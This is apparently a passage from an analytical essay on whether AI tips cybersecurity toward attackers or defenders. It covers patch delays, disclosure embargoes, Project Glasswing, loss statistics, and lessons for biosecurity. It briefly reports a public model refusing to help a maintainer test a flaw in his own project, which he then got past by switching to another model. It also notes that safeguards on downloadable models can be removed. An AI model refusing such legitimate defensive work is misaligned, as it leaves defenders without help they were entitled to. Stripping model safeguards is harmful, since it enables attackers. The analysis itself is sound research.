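Averages don't show how slow the slowest organizations are. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Their main example is Equifax, an American company that keeps credit records. In March 2017, the makers of the web software Apache Struts announced a critical flaw. Equifax learned of it quickly and finished patching within days, except for one old web application that its staff had overlooked. Chinese attackers broke in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans during the 76 days they went unnoticed. Equifax had security staff, and an audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching tools and a full inventory of its systems.

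Murphy and Stone think the shortage of skilled attackers that used to protect careless companies is ending. Those attackers also risked arrest, because investigators could often recognize them by their tools and habits. AI can do much of the work, coach beginners through the rest and leave fewer clues to the attacker's identity. It can also find vulnerable machines and write exploits sooner after a fix comes out. Slow companies would therefore have to install fixes faster than careful companies do today.

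The argument assumes that AI systems keep improving and that criminals can get models that obey them. Murphy and Stone stated both assumptions in 2025 without defending them. Both look sound given the gains on exploit benchmarks and the attacks with AI tools that the FBI and Google reported in 2026.

It is less certain that cheaper break-ins will lead to many more attacks on small targets. The WannaCry attack of 2017 infected hundreds of thousands of computers and did more than $4 billion of damage, but its victims paid the attackers only about $250,000. If attacks on small companies bring in little money, criminals might still ignore most of them. But an attack can do great harm even when it earns little, as WannaCry did.

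Murphy and Stone agree that AI could also help slow companies defend themselves, for instance by keeping an up-to-date list of every machine, which might have caught Equifax's forgotten application. But each company's network is different, so each would have to pay to adapt an inventory or monitoring tool to its own, whereas a tool that reads code works much the same way everywhere. They also doubt that faster repair by software makers would help much, because many attacks succeed long after a fix exists.

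Another objection is that a company might sensibly spend nothing until attackers notice it. Murphy and Stone answer that many companies would then compete for the same few specialists, and that rebuilding old systems can take years. Much of the harm also falls on customers, whom the company often does not have to compensate.

Companies that are slow to patch can speed up fairly easily by replacing their own email servers with an online service, an option Murphy and Stone mention only briefly. They then get the provider's patching speed without hiring anyone. This could considerably reduce the number of badly exposed companies, though it does little for hospitals and factories whose equipment has to stay on site.

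In a 2024 survey of 150 organizations that run industrial equipment, cited by IAPS, only 15 percent installed fixes monthly or more often. Most sectors installed them quarterly or less often. Nearly half of the respondents blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and nearly half feared downtime. Some equipment has no fix to install because its maker no longer supports it. For devices that cannot be patched, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) recommends other protections, such as limiting what a device can connect to so that an intruder who controls it cannot get much further.

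### When a hint is enough

Private disclosure depends on outsiders not finding the flaw before the fix is ready. In April 2026, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) started a debate about this on oss-sec, a mailing list for open-source security. Others on the list reported that separate groups using AI were finding the same flaws while the first report was still secret (oss-sec mailing list, 2026). One contributor argued that people should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public.

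A 90-day embargo made sense when rediscovery was rare. If others find 20 percent of flaws within a year, the top of the range that Herr, Schneier and Morris estimated in 2017, they will find only about 5 percent during the embargo. If they often find the same flaw within days, a long embargo mainly keeps users uninformed. When different searchers find the same flaws, defenders benefit only once the fix reaches users, and until then an attacker is more likely to already have the flaw.

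Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, had another way of keeping flaws secret. They fixed a flaw in public without mentioning that it was dangerous, and told only a closed list of security engineers why the fix mattered. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (jefftk, 2026), by the programmer Jeff Kaufman, describes how this failed around the start of May. A developer shared such a fix, and somebody else recognized what it implied and said so publicly, which ended the embargo. People could always have spotted these fixes, but few had the time to examine every change, as an AI system can.

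That month the kernel's developers changed their rules, using wording that Willy Tarreau proposed and Greg Kroah-Hartman approved (greg k-h, 2026). Under the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, anyone who used AI to find a bug "must treat it as public", because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. This is among the best evidence that separate AI searches find the same bugs, although it is based on the developers' general experience and not a count. Reporters should still not publish the test that triggers the bug. For other flaws, the developers will normally delay publishing a finished fix by at most seven days.

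Events in August cast doubt on how well withholding the test protects users. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, shared a fix for discussion. About ten minutes later, his website began receiving probes for that kind of flaw, Willison (2026) reported in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated systems were watching public code. Some of the probes could have been coincidence, since websites constantly receive automated probes. But he also found that his own AI agents could work out how to exploit the flaw "just by knowing roughly what it was about" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*).

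The PHP leak in October gave attackers a similar hint, but nobody reported mass exploitation in the first days. Attackers may need more than a hint to build a reliable large-scale attack, even if a hint is enough for a capable agent to find the flaw.

A reader of Schneier's blog listed Madhavapeddy's proposals, which include developing fixes in private and releasing software continuously. He also suggests that the companies carrying a website's traffic block an attack before the site has updated, as React's developers arranged with hosting companies in 2025. Developing fixes in private would lose some of the outside review that open-source projects rely on, and blocking traffic protects websites but not most other software.

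The volume of reports also slows disclosure. The file-copying program rclone received about 20 security reports through GitHub in its first ten years and more than 40 in one month of 2026. About three quarters of them contained something that needed attention. GitHub used to assign a CVE number to a confirmed flaw within two or three days, but by August it took three to four weeks, so rclone had to publish fixes without CVE numbers. Organizations that use these numbers to decide what to update may miss such fixes, even though attackers can find the flaws by reading the code.

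### A head start for defenders

The argument for Project Glasswing was that if defenders search for bugs first, attackers will have far fewer zero-days left to find. deSouza expects AI to eventually make code harder to exploit than ever, after a dangerous period, and thinks the strongest models will inevitably become widely available. If so, restricting access only gives defenders more time to make repairs.

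The main criticism is about who received access. In April 2026, IAPS pointed out that the named partners were mostly large technology companies and seemed not to include the big makers of industrial equipment, such as Siemens. Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source security organizations, far less than the $100 million in free use of its models. Mythos Preview also cost about five times as much to run as Claude Opus 4.6, so independent researchers were unlikely to spend thousands of dollars searching programs whose maintainers could pay little or nothing for the results.

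Anthropic has since answered part of this by adding power and water suppliers and offering open-source projects free scans. But small projects still felt left out in late summer. According to the same reader of Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy asked Project Glasswing for access on behalf of OCaml. When the publicly available Claude Fable refused to help him test a flaw in his own project, he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, which did the work. The refusal delayed a defender, and an attacker could have switched models just as easily.

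The head start ends when attackers can get a comparable model that does not refuse. IAPS estimated that Chinese models were about seven months behind American ones and could match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner. That estimate is for general ability, and the gap in writing exploits could be longer or shorter. OpenAI caught up faster. Its GPT-6 Astra, released five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, did better on the same exploit benchmark, though the public version refuses to write exploits. Models that people can download and run themselves matter more to attackers, because users can often remove the safeguards.

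Seven months is much longer than the 43 days that a typical organization takes to fix a known exploited flaw, but a factory that installs fixes once a quarter would get through only two or three rounds in that time. It was also too short for many volunteer projects. In early November, seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. A head start of any length does not protect machines whose makers have stopped issuing fixes.

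### Removing whole kinds of flaws

Developers can reduce the number of urgent fixes users need by preventing certain kinds of flaws. Most of Chrome is written in C++, which allows memory-safety flaws. Memory-safe languages such as Rust normally reject code containing the mistakes that cause these flaws. Google is writing new parts of Chrome in Rust and replacing old parts that have had many flaws, such as the code that reads images and fonts. It hopes AI will speed up rewriting that would otherwise take years.

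Meanwhile, Google is adding protections to the C++ code. About 97 percent of Chrome's own code now passes strict checks against running past the end of a block of memory, a common mistake. Other protections work while the browser runs and slow it down. Google expects their benefits to shrink within a few years, so it sees Rust as the long-term answer.

Memory-safe languages don't prevent mistakes unrelated to memory. Using one would probably have prevented only about a sixth of the vulnerabilities that curl confirmed in 2026. The Log4j flaw was in a program written in Java, which already prevents most memory errors.

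Formal verification can go further than testing, which only shows that a program behaves correctly on the inputs somebody tried. It proves mathematically that the program has a certain property on every input the proof covers, and another program checks each step. This used to take an enormous amount of work. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with a company called Theorem.

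These proofs give real but narrow guarantees. For example, they show that test programs built from a library used with RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error, but only when the program does one thing at a time and the input stays below a set size. Programs that do several things at once can have the timing errors that Chauvin expects AI to miss. A proof about memory also doesn't show that a program lets only the right people see a file. To prove that, someone would have to state exactly who the right people are, which can be as hard as checking the code.

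A proof also covers only the version of the code that Claude examined. In some of the libraries, Claude had to fix bugs before it could prove anything, and programs that include older copies of those libraries still contain the bugs.

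## Whether the data can show which side AI favors

Flaw counts, exploit tests, attack records and patching times are all relevant to the offense-defense balance, but none of them measures it. The balance varies from one pair of opponents to the next, as Withers (2025) points out in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the American think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

To measure which side AI favors at a single company, a researcher would need to know what an attacker must spend to break in and what the company must spend to prevent that. Researchers know part of the attacker's cost, such as the about $2,000 that Claude Mythos Preview needed for each Windows exploit. The defender's cost is harder to find, because a company that has had no break-ins can't tell whether its spending stopped attackers or nobody tried to break in.

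Another approach is to add victims' losses from attacks to everyone's spending on protection, and compare the total with what it would have been without AI. The two approaches can give different answers because cheaper attacks can raise losses even if defense gets cheaper at the same rate.

### How the usual numbers mislead

The number of flaws that defenders find depends on how hard they look and what they count as a flaw. Mozilla fixed 423 Firefox flaws in April 2026. That number would be the same whether attackers already knew of a hundred of the flaws or none, but the fixes would have protected users far more in the first case.

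Google and VulnCheck count each exploited flaw once, however many victims it has. A flaw that spies use against one embassy adds as much to the total as each of the PaperCut flaws, which attackers used against hundreds of organizations. If AI let criminals attack ten times as many companies through the same flaws, neither count would change.

Benchmark scores show what a model can do when nobody is defending the target. Of the four security benchmarks that Bengio and colleagues chart, only one tests a job that belongs mainly to defenders, analyzing malicious software. It is easier to build an automatic test for breaking into a program than for installing a fix safely in a hospital. AI may seem to be improving faster at attack partly because researchers test attack more.

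### Why a fair comparison is hard

Nobody can observe a version of 2026 without AI. The closest substitute is to compare firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with firms that did not, as the study of Project Glasswing did. But attackers who find one firm harder to break into may move to another. The comparison would then include AI's benefit to the first firm but not the harm to the second.

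Many intrusions also stay hidden, and some cause no losses for years. According to Withers, US intelligence agencies have confirmed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers have broken into American critical infrastructure, which they could disrupt in a crisis. Until they disrupt it, these break-ins add nothing to any measure of losses.

CVE records have no standard label for AI's involvement, and labels based on victims' reports are unreliable. The FBI asks people who report internet crime whether AI played a part. In the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), 22,364 complaints mention AI, with losses of $893 million, mostly from investment scams. Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints mention AI, and those 16 report no losses. A person may recognize a cloned voice, but a company that finds its files locked usually can't tell whether AI wrote the attacker's code.

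Much of the remaining evidence comes from companies that sell protection. In Hinton's *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says* (2026), Max Henderson of Kroll, an investigations firm that earns money by responding to attacks, says the industry has changed more in six months than in the previous six years, and he credits AI for the change. A day later, in Hinton's *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In* (2026), Lauren Winchester of the insurer Travelers said that most ransomware gangs had not needed AI, because they could still get in through badly protected remote-access systems or with stolen access bought from brokers. Both could be right, since AI can speed up criminals who would have managed without it.

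Even accurate counts would be hard to interpret. Epoch AI pointed out that spending on AI searches rose as the models improved, so either could explain a jump in flaws found. AI companies also restricted their strongest models, and their public versions refuse many requests, so a year with few attacks could mean that the models favor defenders or that attackers could not get them.

The period is also very short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and many of the best figures on losses stop at the end of 2025 or in June 2026.

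### What happened to losses

Losses are closer to what matters than a count of flaws. The most closely tracked losses come from ransomware, malicious software that locks an organization's files until the organization pays. Many gangs now steal data as well as, or instead of, locking it, and threaten to publish what they stole.

The ransom payments in the table are those that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, could identify, as reported in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The counts of victims named on gangs' websites come from two security firms, Zscaler and Flashpoint. Zscaler's counts are in Hinton's *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't* (2026), and Flashpoint's are in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026). The figures from US insurance regulators are in Hinton's *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report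 Shows* (2026). Those from the insurers Coalition and At-Bay are in Insurance Times' *The data suggests a turning point in the economics of ransomware* (2026) and Help Net Security's *Ransomware, fraud, and lawsuits drive cyber insurance claims to new peaks*.

| Measure | Period | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom payments (Chainalysis) | 2025 | down 8%, to $820 million |
| Victims named by gangs (Zscaler) | April 2025 to March 2026 | down 3%, to 7,366 |
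| Victims named by gangs (Flashpoint) | January to June 2026 | up 45%, to 6,256 |
| Claims per policy (US regulators) | 2025 | down about 10% |
| Coalition's claims | 2025 | 3% more frequent, average cost down 19% |
| At-Bay's claims | 2025 | 7% more frequent, average cost at a record $221,000 |

The fall in payments is provisional. Chainalysis first put the 2024 total at $813 million and later raised it to $892 million. It says the 2025 total may also grow past $900 million, which would turn the fall into a rise of about 1 percent. Neither a fall nor a 1 percent rise resembles the rapid growth in AI's abilities. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, found that reported payments peaked at about $1.1 billion in 2023, before AI could write exploits for hard targets.

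The regulators highlight a rise in losses, but the number of policies grew by 33 percent while claims grew by 20 percent. Insurers paid out 53 percent of their premiums in claims, up from 48.7 percent, partly because prices had been falling. Total premiums grew by only 3.5 percent, so payouts grew by roughly 13 percent, much less than the number of policies. Comparisons with the number of policies could mislead if most of the new policies were small.

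Ransomware figures from 2026 show more victims, but they don't clearly show that criminals made more money. Hinton's *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (2026) reports that GuidePoint, a security firm that negotiates with ransomware gangs, counted a record 2,760 victims in the third quarter. GuidePoint handled 29 negotiations, up from 18 a year earlier, but the share of its clients who paid fell from half to about a fifth. By these figures, about nine clients paid $2.2 million in total in 2025 and about six paid $1.9 million in 2026.

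A few large cases can dominate the totals. According to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), the average ransom rose 176 percent in the second quarter of 2026, to $1.9 million, while the median halved to $150,000. Much of the rise in the average came from one gang that stole law firms' records by deceiving people rather than by attacking software.

Ransoms are also a small part of the harm. An attack in September 2025 stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for more than five weeks and cost about $2.5 billion, according to Hinton's *Half Of This Year's Manufacturing Ransomware* (2026). That is about three times all the ransom payments Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. One such attack can therefore determine whether losses rise in a given year.

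Official figures leave out most of this. The FBI recorded ransomware losses of $60 million in 2023, $12 million in 2024 and $32 million in 2025, while the number of complaints rose every year. The FBI warns that the totals are artificially low, because they normally leave out lost business and some victims report no amount. According to CyberScoop, an unknown number of victims never report the crime.

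### Losses that began with a software flaw

Total losses combine every kind of attack, so a better test of AI bug finding would count only losses from attacks that began with a software flaw. The insurer Resilience comes closest with its *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), which sorts its losses by cause up to June 2026. No claims from the first half of 2026 showed signs of a fully automated attack or the use of a flaw discovered by a frontier model. Known flaws caused 7 percent of losses, down from 25 percent in the second half of 2024.

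Losses from flaws fell in dollars too, so their share didn't shrink just because other losses grew. Multiplying Resilience's figures for the number of claims, the share that led to a loss and the average loss gives total losses of about $2.5 million per 100 policies in the second half of 2024 and about $730,000 in the first half of 2026. Flaws would account for roughly $635,000 of the first total and $50,000 of the second.

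This is some evidence against an immediate surge in damage from AI-found flaws. But the figures are unstable. In the first half of 2024, flaws caused less than 1 percent of losses. Some recent claims may still become more expensive. Resilience's clients have average revenues of about $2 billion, so they are not the small, careless firms that Murphy and Stone worry about. Resilience also may not be able to tell whether an attacker used AI to write an exploit.

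Other sources disagree about whether exploited flaws are becoming a more common way for attackers to break in. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) says that 31 percent of breaches in 2025 began with an exploited flaw, more than with any other method. The security company Sophos (2026) surveyed 2,158 technology and security managers whose organizations ransomware had hit in the previous year, and only 18 percent blamed an exploited flaw, down 14 points. Both figures could be accurate, because Verizon's covers all kinds of breaches and Sophos's covers only ransomware.

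Losses also depend on defenders' other precautions. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber insureds gain momentum against attackers, but supply chain challenges remain* reports that the severity of its claims fell by more than 50% in the first half of 2025. Allianz credits large companies' spending on security and says attackers were turning to smaller firms. Losses among insured companies could keep falling while uninsured companies lose more.

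### How two major reports judge the balance

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues called it uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They judged that AI had very likely contributed to the increase in phishing, in which criminals trick people into giving up passwords or money. It had also helped speed up the development of attacks, but probably less than other factors had. AI seemed to have played a limited part in the growth of data theft. Overall, it had mostly made existing methods faster or more widespread.

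Some of that evidence was soon out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that nobody had reported a fully automated attack in the real world. Within months, the security firm Sysdig documented a ransomware operation called JADEPUFFER. According to Resilience, it ran without a human operator, from scouting the target to destroying its data.

Withers was more optimistic about defenders in September 2025, concluding that AI tended to help them "on the margin". AI can monitor a large network at all hours and respond as fast as an automated attack, and defenders can pool what they learn. But Withers names three developments that could reverse this advantage.

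The cost of running the best models could rise until defenders can't afford to search all their code, while an attacker pays to search only one promising part. This depends on whether flaws run out. Withers thinks complex software contains an effectively inexhaustible number of them, whereas Mozilla thinks the number is finite and Chauvin expects defenders to find nearly all the severe ones. If Withers is right, whoever spends more on a given piece of code will keep finding new flaws in it. Falling prices reduce this problem somewhat, since Withers estimates that the cost of any given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year.

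Attackers could also automate whole operations. Withers notes that cyberattacks played a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine because sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work. AI could remove that delay and make such attacks more useful in war. JADEPUFFER and the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks suggest that automation has advanced considerably since the CNAS report, though neither involved a well-defended target with people responding. Such a military advantage might not show up in insurance claims until a war began.

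The remaining danger is that AI stays unreliable, which hampers defenders more than attackers. Bengio and colleagues add that the lack of a standard way to check the quality of AI security tools slows their adoption in critical sectors.

According to both reports, the outcome depends partly on choices, such as who gets access to the models and which research governments fund. If so, measurements from 2026 reflect that year's restrictions, and the same models could produce different results under other rules.

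### One balance or many

AI may favor defenders in one task, such as checking new Chrome code before release, and attackers in another, such as turning published fixes into exploits. Phishing differs from both because a software update can't stop a person from believing a convincing voice.

An overall answer would have to weight each task by the harm it accounts for. In Resilience's latest figures, deception of people caused 85 percent of losses and software flaws caused 7 percent. If AI eliminated every loss from flaws but increased losses from deception by 10 percent, total losses would still rise. For a factory with equipment that nobody can update, flaws might matter far more, and the same changes could reduce its losses.

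In principle, someone could still add all the harm and all the spending on defense into a single total. That total would help a government decide whether people were worse off, but it would be less useful to an AI company deciding whether to release a bug-finding model, because most of the total would come from other uses of AI.

### Tests for the next two years

By the end of 2028, the following observations could give a better indication of which way the balance is moving.

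| Observation | Would suggest that AI helps attackers more | Would suggest that AI helps defenders more |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models search the same old version of a program on the same budget | each finds about as many new severe flaws as the one before | new severe flaws become rare |
| Zero-day attacks on heavily searched and little-searched products | both rise | attacks on searched products fall without an equal rise elsewhere |
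| Attacks after a model as capable as Mythos Preview becomes free to download | a rise that lasts more than a year | no rise, or a short one |
| Insured losses from software flaws, per policy | a steady rise, especially among small firms | level or falling losses at firms of all sizes |
| Prices that buyers pay for zero-day exploits | falling prices | rising prices |

Keeping the budget the same in the first test would separate the effect of better models from the effect of higher spending. The researchers should count only previously unreported flaws, since a newer model's training data may include reports of the others. The comparison between products is meant to detect whether attackers move from one product to another.

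The release of a capable downloadable model would allow the clearest before-and-after comparison because the date would be public, although other things would change around the same time. Insurers could help by reporting losses by cause and company size, using the same method every year. Exploit prices are the closest thing to a direct measure of attackers' costs, but they also rise when more governments want to buy them.

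High losses from software flaws in 2027 would not settle the question, because Chauvin and the average expert in the 2025 survey both expected attackers to have an advantage around then. The results for 2028 would be more informative. If losses were still accelerating after two years of searching and fixing, Chauvin's forecast of a short dangerous period would look much weaker.

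## What the results say about biology and general AI risk

If the tests for 2028 clearly showed that AI favors attackers or defenders in software, many people would treat that as evidence about engineered diseases, fraud and AI systems that escape human control. Whether they would be right depends on how much each general argument relies on computer security and how closely the other fields resemble it.

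### Four general arguments

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, so continued progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless governments become far better at stopping dangerous people and at cooperating with one another. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

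The danger from a technology depends on how easy it is to use and how much harm one use can do. Bostrom imagines a world in which five people with some skill could build a small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities in that world would probably survive. If the five people could instead make a biological agent that killed billions after a single release, civilization would probably fall within a few years.

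A result in computer security would hardly change the odds of the vulnerable world hypothesis. The hypothesis requires only one technology, among all possible inventions, that would destroy civilization by default, so good news about software is weak evidence about the rest. Bad news would have to be far worse than anything so far to raise the odds much. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover, for example, cost about $2.5 billion, which is roughly 0.002 percent of a year's world output.

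We can learn more from software about differential technological development, a policy Bostrom favors, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. Project Glasswing is a small trial of this policy. If the programs its partners searched become much safer before attackers have comparable models, people will have succeeded in putting protection first for at least one technology. Bostrom warns that delay is no solution where destruction keeps its advantage even after both sides have the best possible tools.

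In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely much more heavily on computer security. They argue that nobody can build a model that is impossible to misuse, because the harm in a request often depends on facts the model doesn't have. For example, a request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a thief. They conclude that protection has to come later, where attackers act, through email filters, safer browsers and checks on people who order biological materials. They also think that giving defenders powerful AI often gives them the advantage, citing Google's use of language models in fuzzing.

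Kapoor and Narayanan extended the argument in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They cite fuzzing as a precedent, since it became a standard defensive tool without any government restricting it. They admit that earlier such changes were painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk. But they expect strict controls on AI models to gain only a few months before comparable models spread. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks.

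A lasting advantage for attackers in software would damage this argument more than any of the others, because the fuzzing precedent is its best evidence. The policy could survive, since hospitals would then need more protection. The argument is weaker on the speed of adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to adopt AI slowly, which would delay its effect on jobs, and they note that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organization. But most defenders are organizations, so if they adopt AI that slowly, good defensive tools could exist for years before protecting many people.

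In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) points out that the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over. The share of the world's people who die in war each year shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a million-fold without a noticeable change in biological attacks. Tabarrok suggests the balance is stable because attackers are also defenders. An invader has to hold the land it conquers, and a hacker has to protect their own computers.

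In comments under the essay, Ben Stewart objected that deaths in war do not measure the balance between offense and defense, and that castles, cannons, machine guns and tanks each seem to have shifted it. Wei Dai also objected that someone who wants to destroy the world with a disease isn't defending anything. Tabarrok's explanation also fits cybercrime badly, because hospitals don't attack ransomware gangs.

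Computer security is one of Tabarrok's three main cases, so a large and lasting shift there would count directly against the claim. A return to rough parity would support it only weakly. Tabarrok's standard is whether cyberattacks have come to endanger a large share of the online economy, and losses could double without reaching that point.

*A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* gives an economic reason for the balance to be stable. If $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would pay for any protection that cost less than the carrier. Targets therefore have reason to spend more on defense when a new weapon threatens more. Software partly fits this argument, since Google and Mozilla put great effort into repairs after AI exposed hundreds of flaws. But the argument assumes that affordable protection exists and that the people who could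 buy it are the ones an attack would harm. Neither was true for Equifax's customers, who had no say in how the company looked after its servers.

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, recommends speeding up technologies that make defense easier without giving more power to central authorities, such as open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and secure software. Buterin's reasons are political as well as practical, because where attack is easy, people tend to end up under the rule of whoever can protect them.

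Bug finding shows how hard this advice is to follow. Bug finders are dual-use, so improving them does not by itself make defense easier. Memory-safe languages and formal verification fit the advice better because they do little to help attackers. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but one company chose who received it, the kind of central control Buterin distrusts. If restricted access turns out to protect people much better than open release, Buterin's two aims will conflict.

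Buterin takes most seriously the objection that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, before anybody has built the defenses. For that case, he considers making people legally liable if an AI hacks their equipment and uses it to cause catastrophic harm, which would give every owner of a computer network a reason to secure it. A stronger measure would be the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two to gain time. The patching data suggest that this would be long enough for well-run software companies but too short for much of the world's industrial equipment.

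### Why publishing a software flaw is a special case

In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator, and called its gradual release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on computer security when they replied that attackers would soon build their own version and that defenders needed to study the model. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned both groups against assuming that lessons from software apply elsewhere.

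Shevlane and Dafoe list the conditions that decide whether publishing dangerous knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. Publication gives attackers little if they would have learned the same thing anyway, or if they lack the skill to use it. The attackers who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", able to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Publication helps defenders only if a good remedy is possible and they can spread it at a reasonable cost.

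Software flaws meet these conditions unusually well. Other people are likely to find the same flaw, so secrecy protects little. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe set this against several harder cases:

- Drones can approach an oil facility from many directions and strike many parts of it, so no single barrier keeps them out.
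- In 2003, a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. The only complete remedy was to replace the systems, building by building.
- If scientists had published methods of enriching uranium in the 1960s, India and Pakistan would have become better able to destroy each other's cities. The design of an enrichment machine doesn't help anybody build a better bunker.

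The findings of 2026 make software look less favorable to defenders than Shevlane and Dafoe thought. Fixes can pass every automatic test and still be wrong, and organizations took a median of 43 days to close flaws that attackers were already using. AI also changes who is in the Goldilocks zone. A model can bring beginners into the zone by giving them the skill to turn a published fix into an attack. It can also find many flaws by itself, so people with a good model gain less from a publication. The Linux developers use similar reasoning in their rule that anyone who finds a bug with AI must treat it as public.

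These corrections bring software closer to the harder fields, but they do not make the harder fields any easier.

### Five features to compare

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their conditions for publishing research, but the conditions can be adapted to AI systems that search for weaknesses, because a defender needs a remedy just as much when an AI model finds the weakness. The comparison below also considers the number of weaknesses, the speed of feedback and the harm from a single attack.

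| Feature | Software | Biology | Fraud and persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can defenders run the attacker's tool on what they protect? | Yes, on a copy of the program | Not on people, but they can test controls on materials | Partly, with practice scams |
| How fast and cheap is a fix? | Hours to weeks to write, almost free to copy, often weeks to install | Months to decades to develop, and factories must make every dose | New rules and habits, which spread slowly |
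| Is the stock of weaknesses finite? | Perhaps, for one version of a program | Not in a way that lets defenders use it up | No, because trust is useful and people keep it |
| How quickly do results show? | Minutes in a test, days to months for attacks | Attacks are too rare to count | Soon for theft, perhaps never for persuasion |
| What is the worst harm from one success? | Billions of dollars, or more if it disables vital services | Potentially millions of deaths or more | Usually one victim's money |

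### Biology

A developer can let an AI system attack a copy of a program thousands of times, and the worst result is a crashed test machine. Nobody can do this with human bodies. A laboratory that made a dangerous disease to study it would risk an accident. Studying the threat may not produce a remedy either. When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in 2020, there was still no HIV vaccine, nearly four decades after scientists identified the virus.

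Covid-19 shows how quickly a countermeasure can arrive in a favorable case. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and that December Britain became the first country to authorize a vaccine that had passed a large clinical trial. It was the fastest vaccine development ever, helped by years of earlier research on related viruses and huge public spending. About half of the world's people had received a first dose by November 2021, about 22 months after the sequence came out. React's developers published their fix four days after they received the report of the flaw, and every website could download the same copy.

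AI may speed up vaccine design, but people still have to test the vaccine on volunteers, manufacture it and deliver it. Volunteers need time to develop immunity, and researchers need time to see whether they fall ill. A software company can replace a bad fix the next day, but a bad vaccine could injure people and make others refuse later vaccines.

General protections avoid much of this delay because they work against diseases that nobody has identified yet. Buterin describes an imaginary outbreak in 2042 in which instructions for making a vaccine are available within weeks, but most people rely on filtered air in the meantime. About 60 percent of people also wear masks when a pocket detector finds the virus and stay home if they test positive. Together these measures stop the outbreak within two months. The story is not evidence that the measures are feasible, but it illustrates the biological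 counterpart of writing software in Rust, which prevents a whole kind of flaw in advance.

The search model shows why the lack of quick fixes matters so much. It assumes that defenders close every weakness they find. Suppose instead that they can close only a share f of them in time. Out of 1,000 weaknesses, with each side finding any given one with probability p, the attacker is left with

1,000 × p × (1 − f × p)

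weaknesses to use. The table gives the result for three values of f.

| Chance p that a side finds a given weakness | Defenders close all they find (f = 1) | Defenders close half (f = 0.5) | Defenders close none (f = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 20 | about 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 375 | 500 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 495 | 900 |

The attacker's stock starts to fall once p passes 1/(2f). If f is one half or less, p can never pass that point, so better searching by both sides always helps the attacker. In the long run, better searching can favor defenders only if they repair more than half of the bugs they find before attackers can use them.

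Nobody knows f for biology, and nobody can count the body's weaknesses as if they were lines of faulty code. Vaccination also doesn't remove a weakness the way a fix does, because a new virus may get around the immunity it gives. Chris Said, replying to Tabarrok, pointed out that if making viruses became easy, defenders might need hundreds of vaccines, and few people would want to take them all. For software on devices whose makers no longer issue updates, f is close to zero, so the formula favors attackers.

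Computer security researchers can learn from thousands of attacks a year, but biological attacks are so rare that we can infer little about the risk from a long period without one. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 2 percent a year, there would still be a 60 percent chance of 25 years without one. Tabarrok's observation that cheap genome reading has brought no rise in attacks is therefore consistent with quite different levels of danger. Defenders do get practice from natural outbreaks, which require much the same tests, vaccines and hospital care as an attack would.

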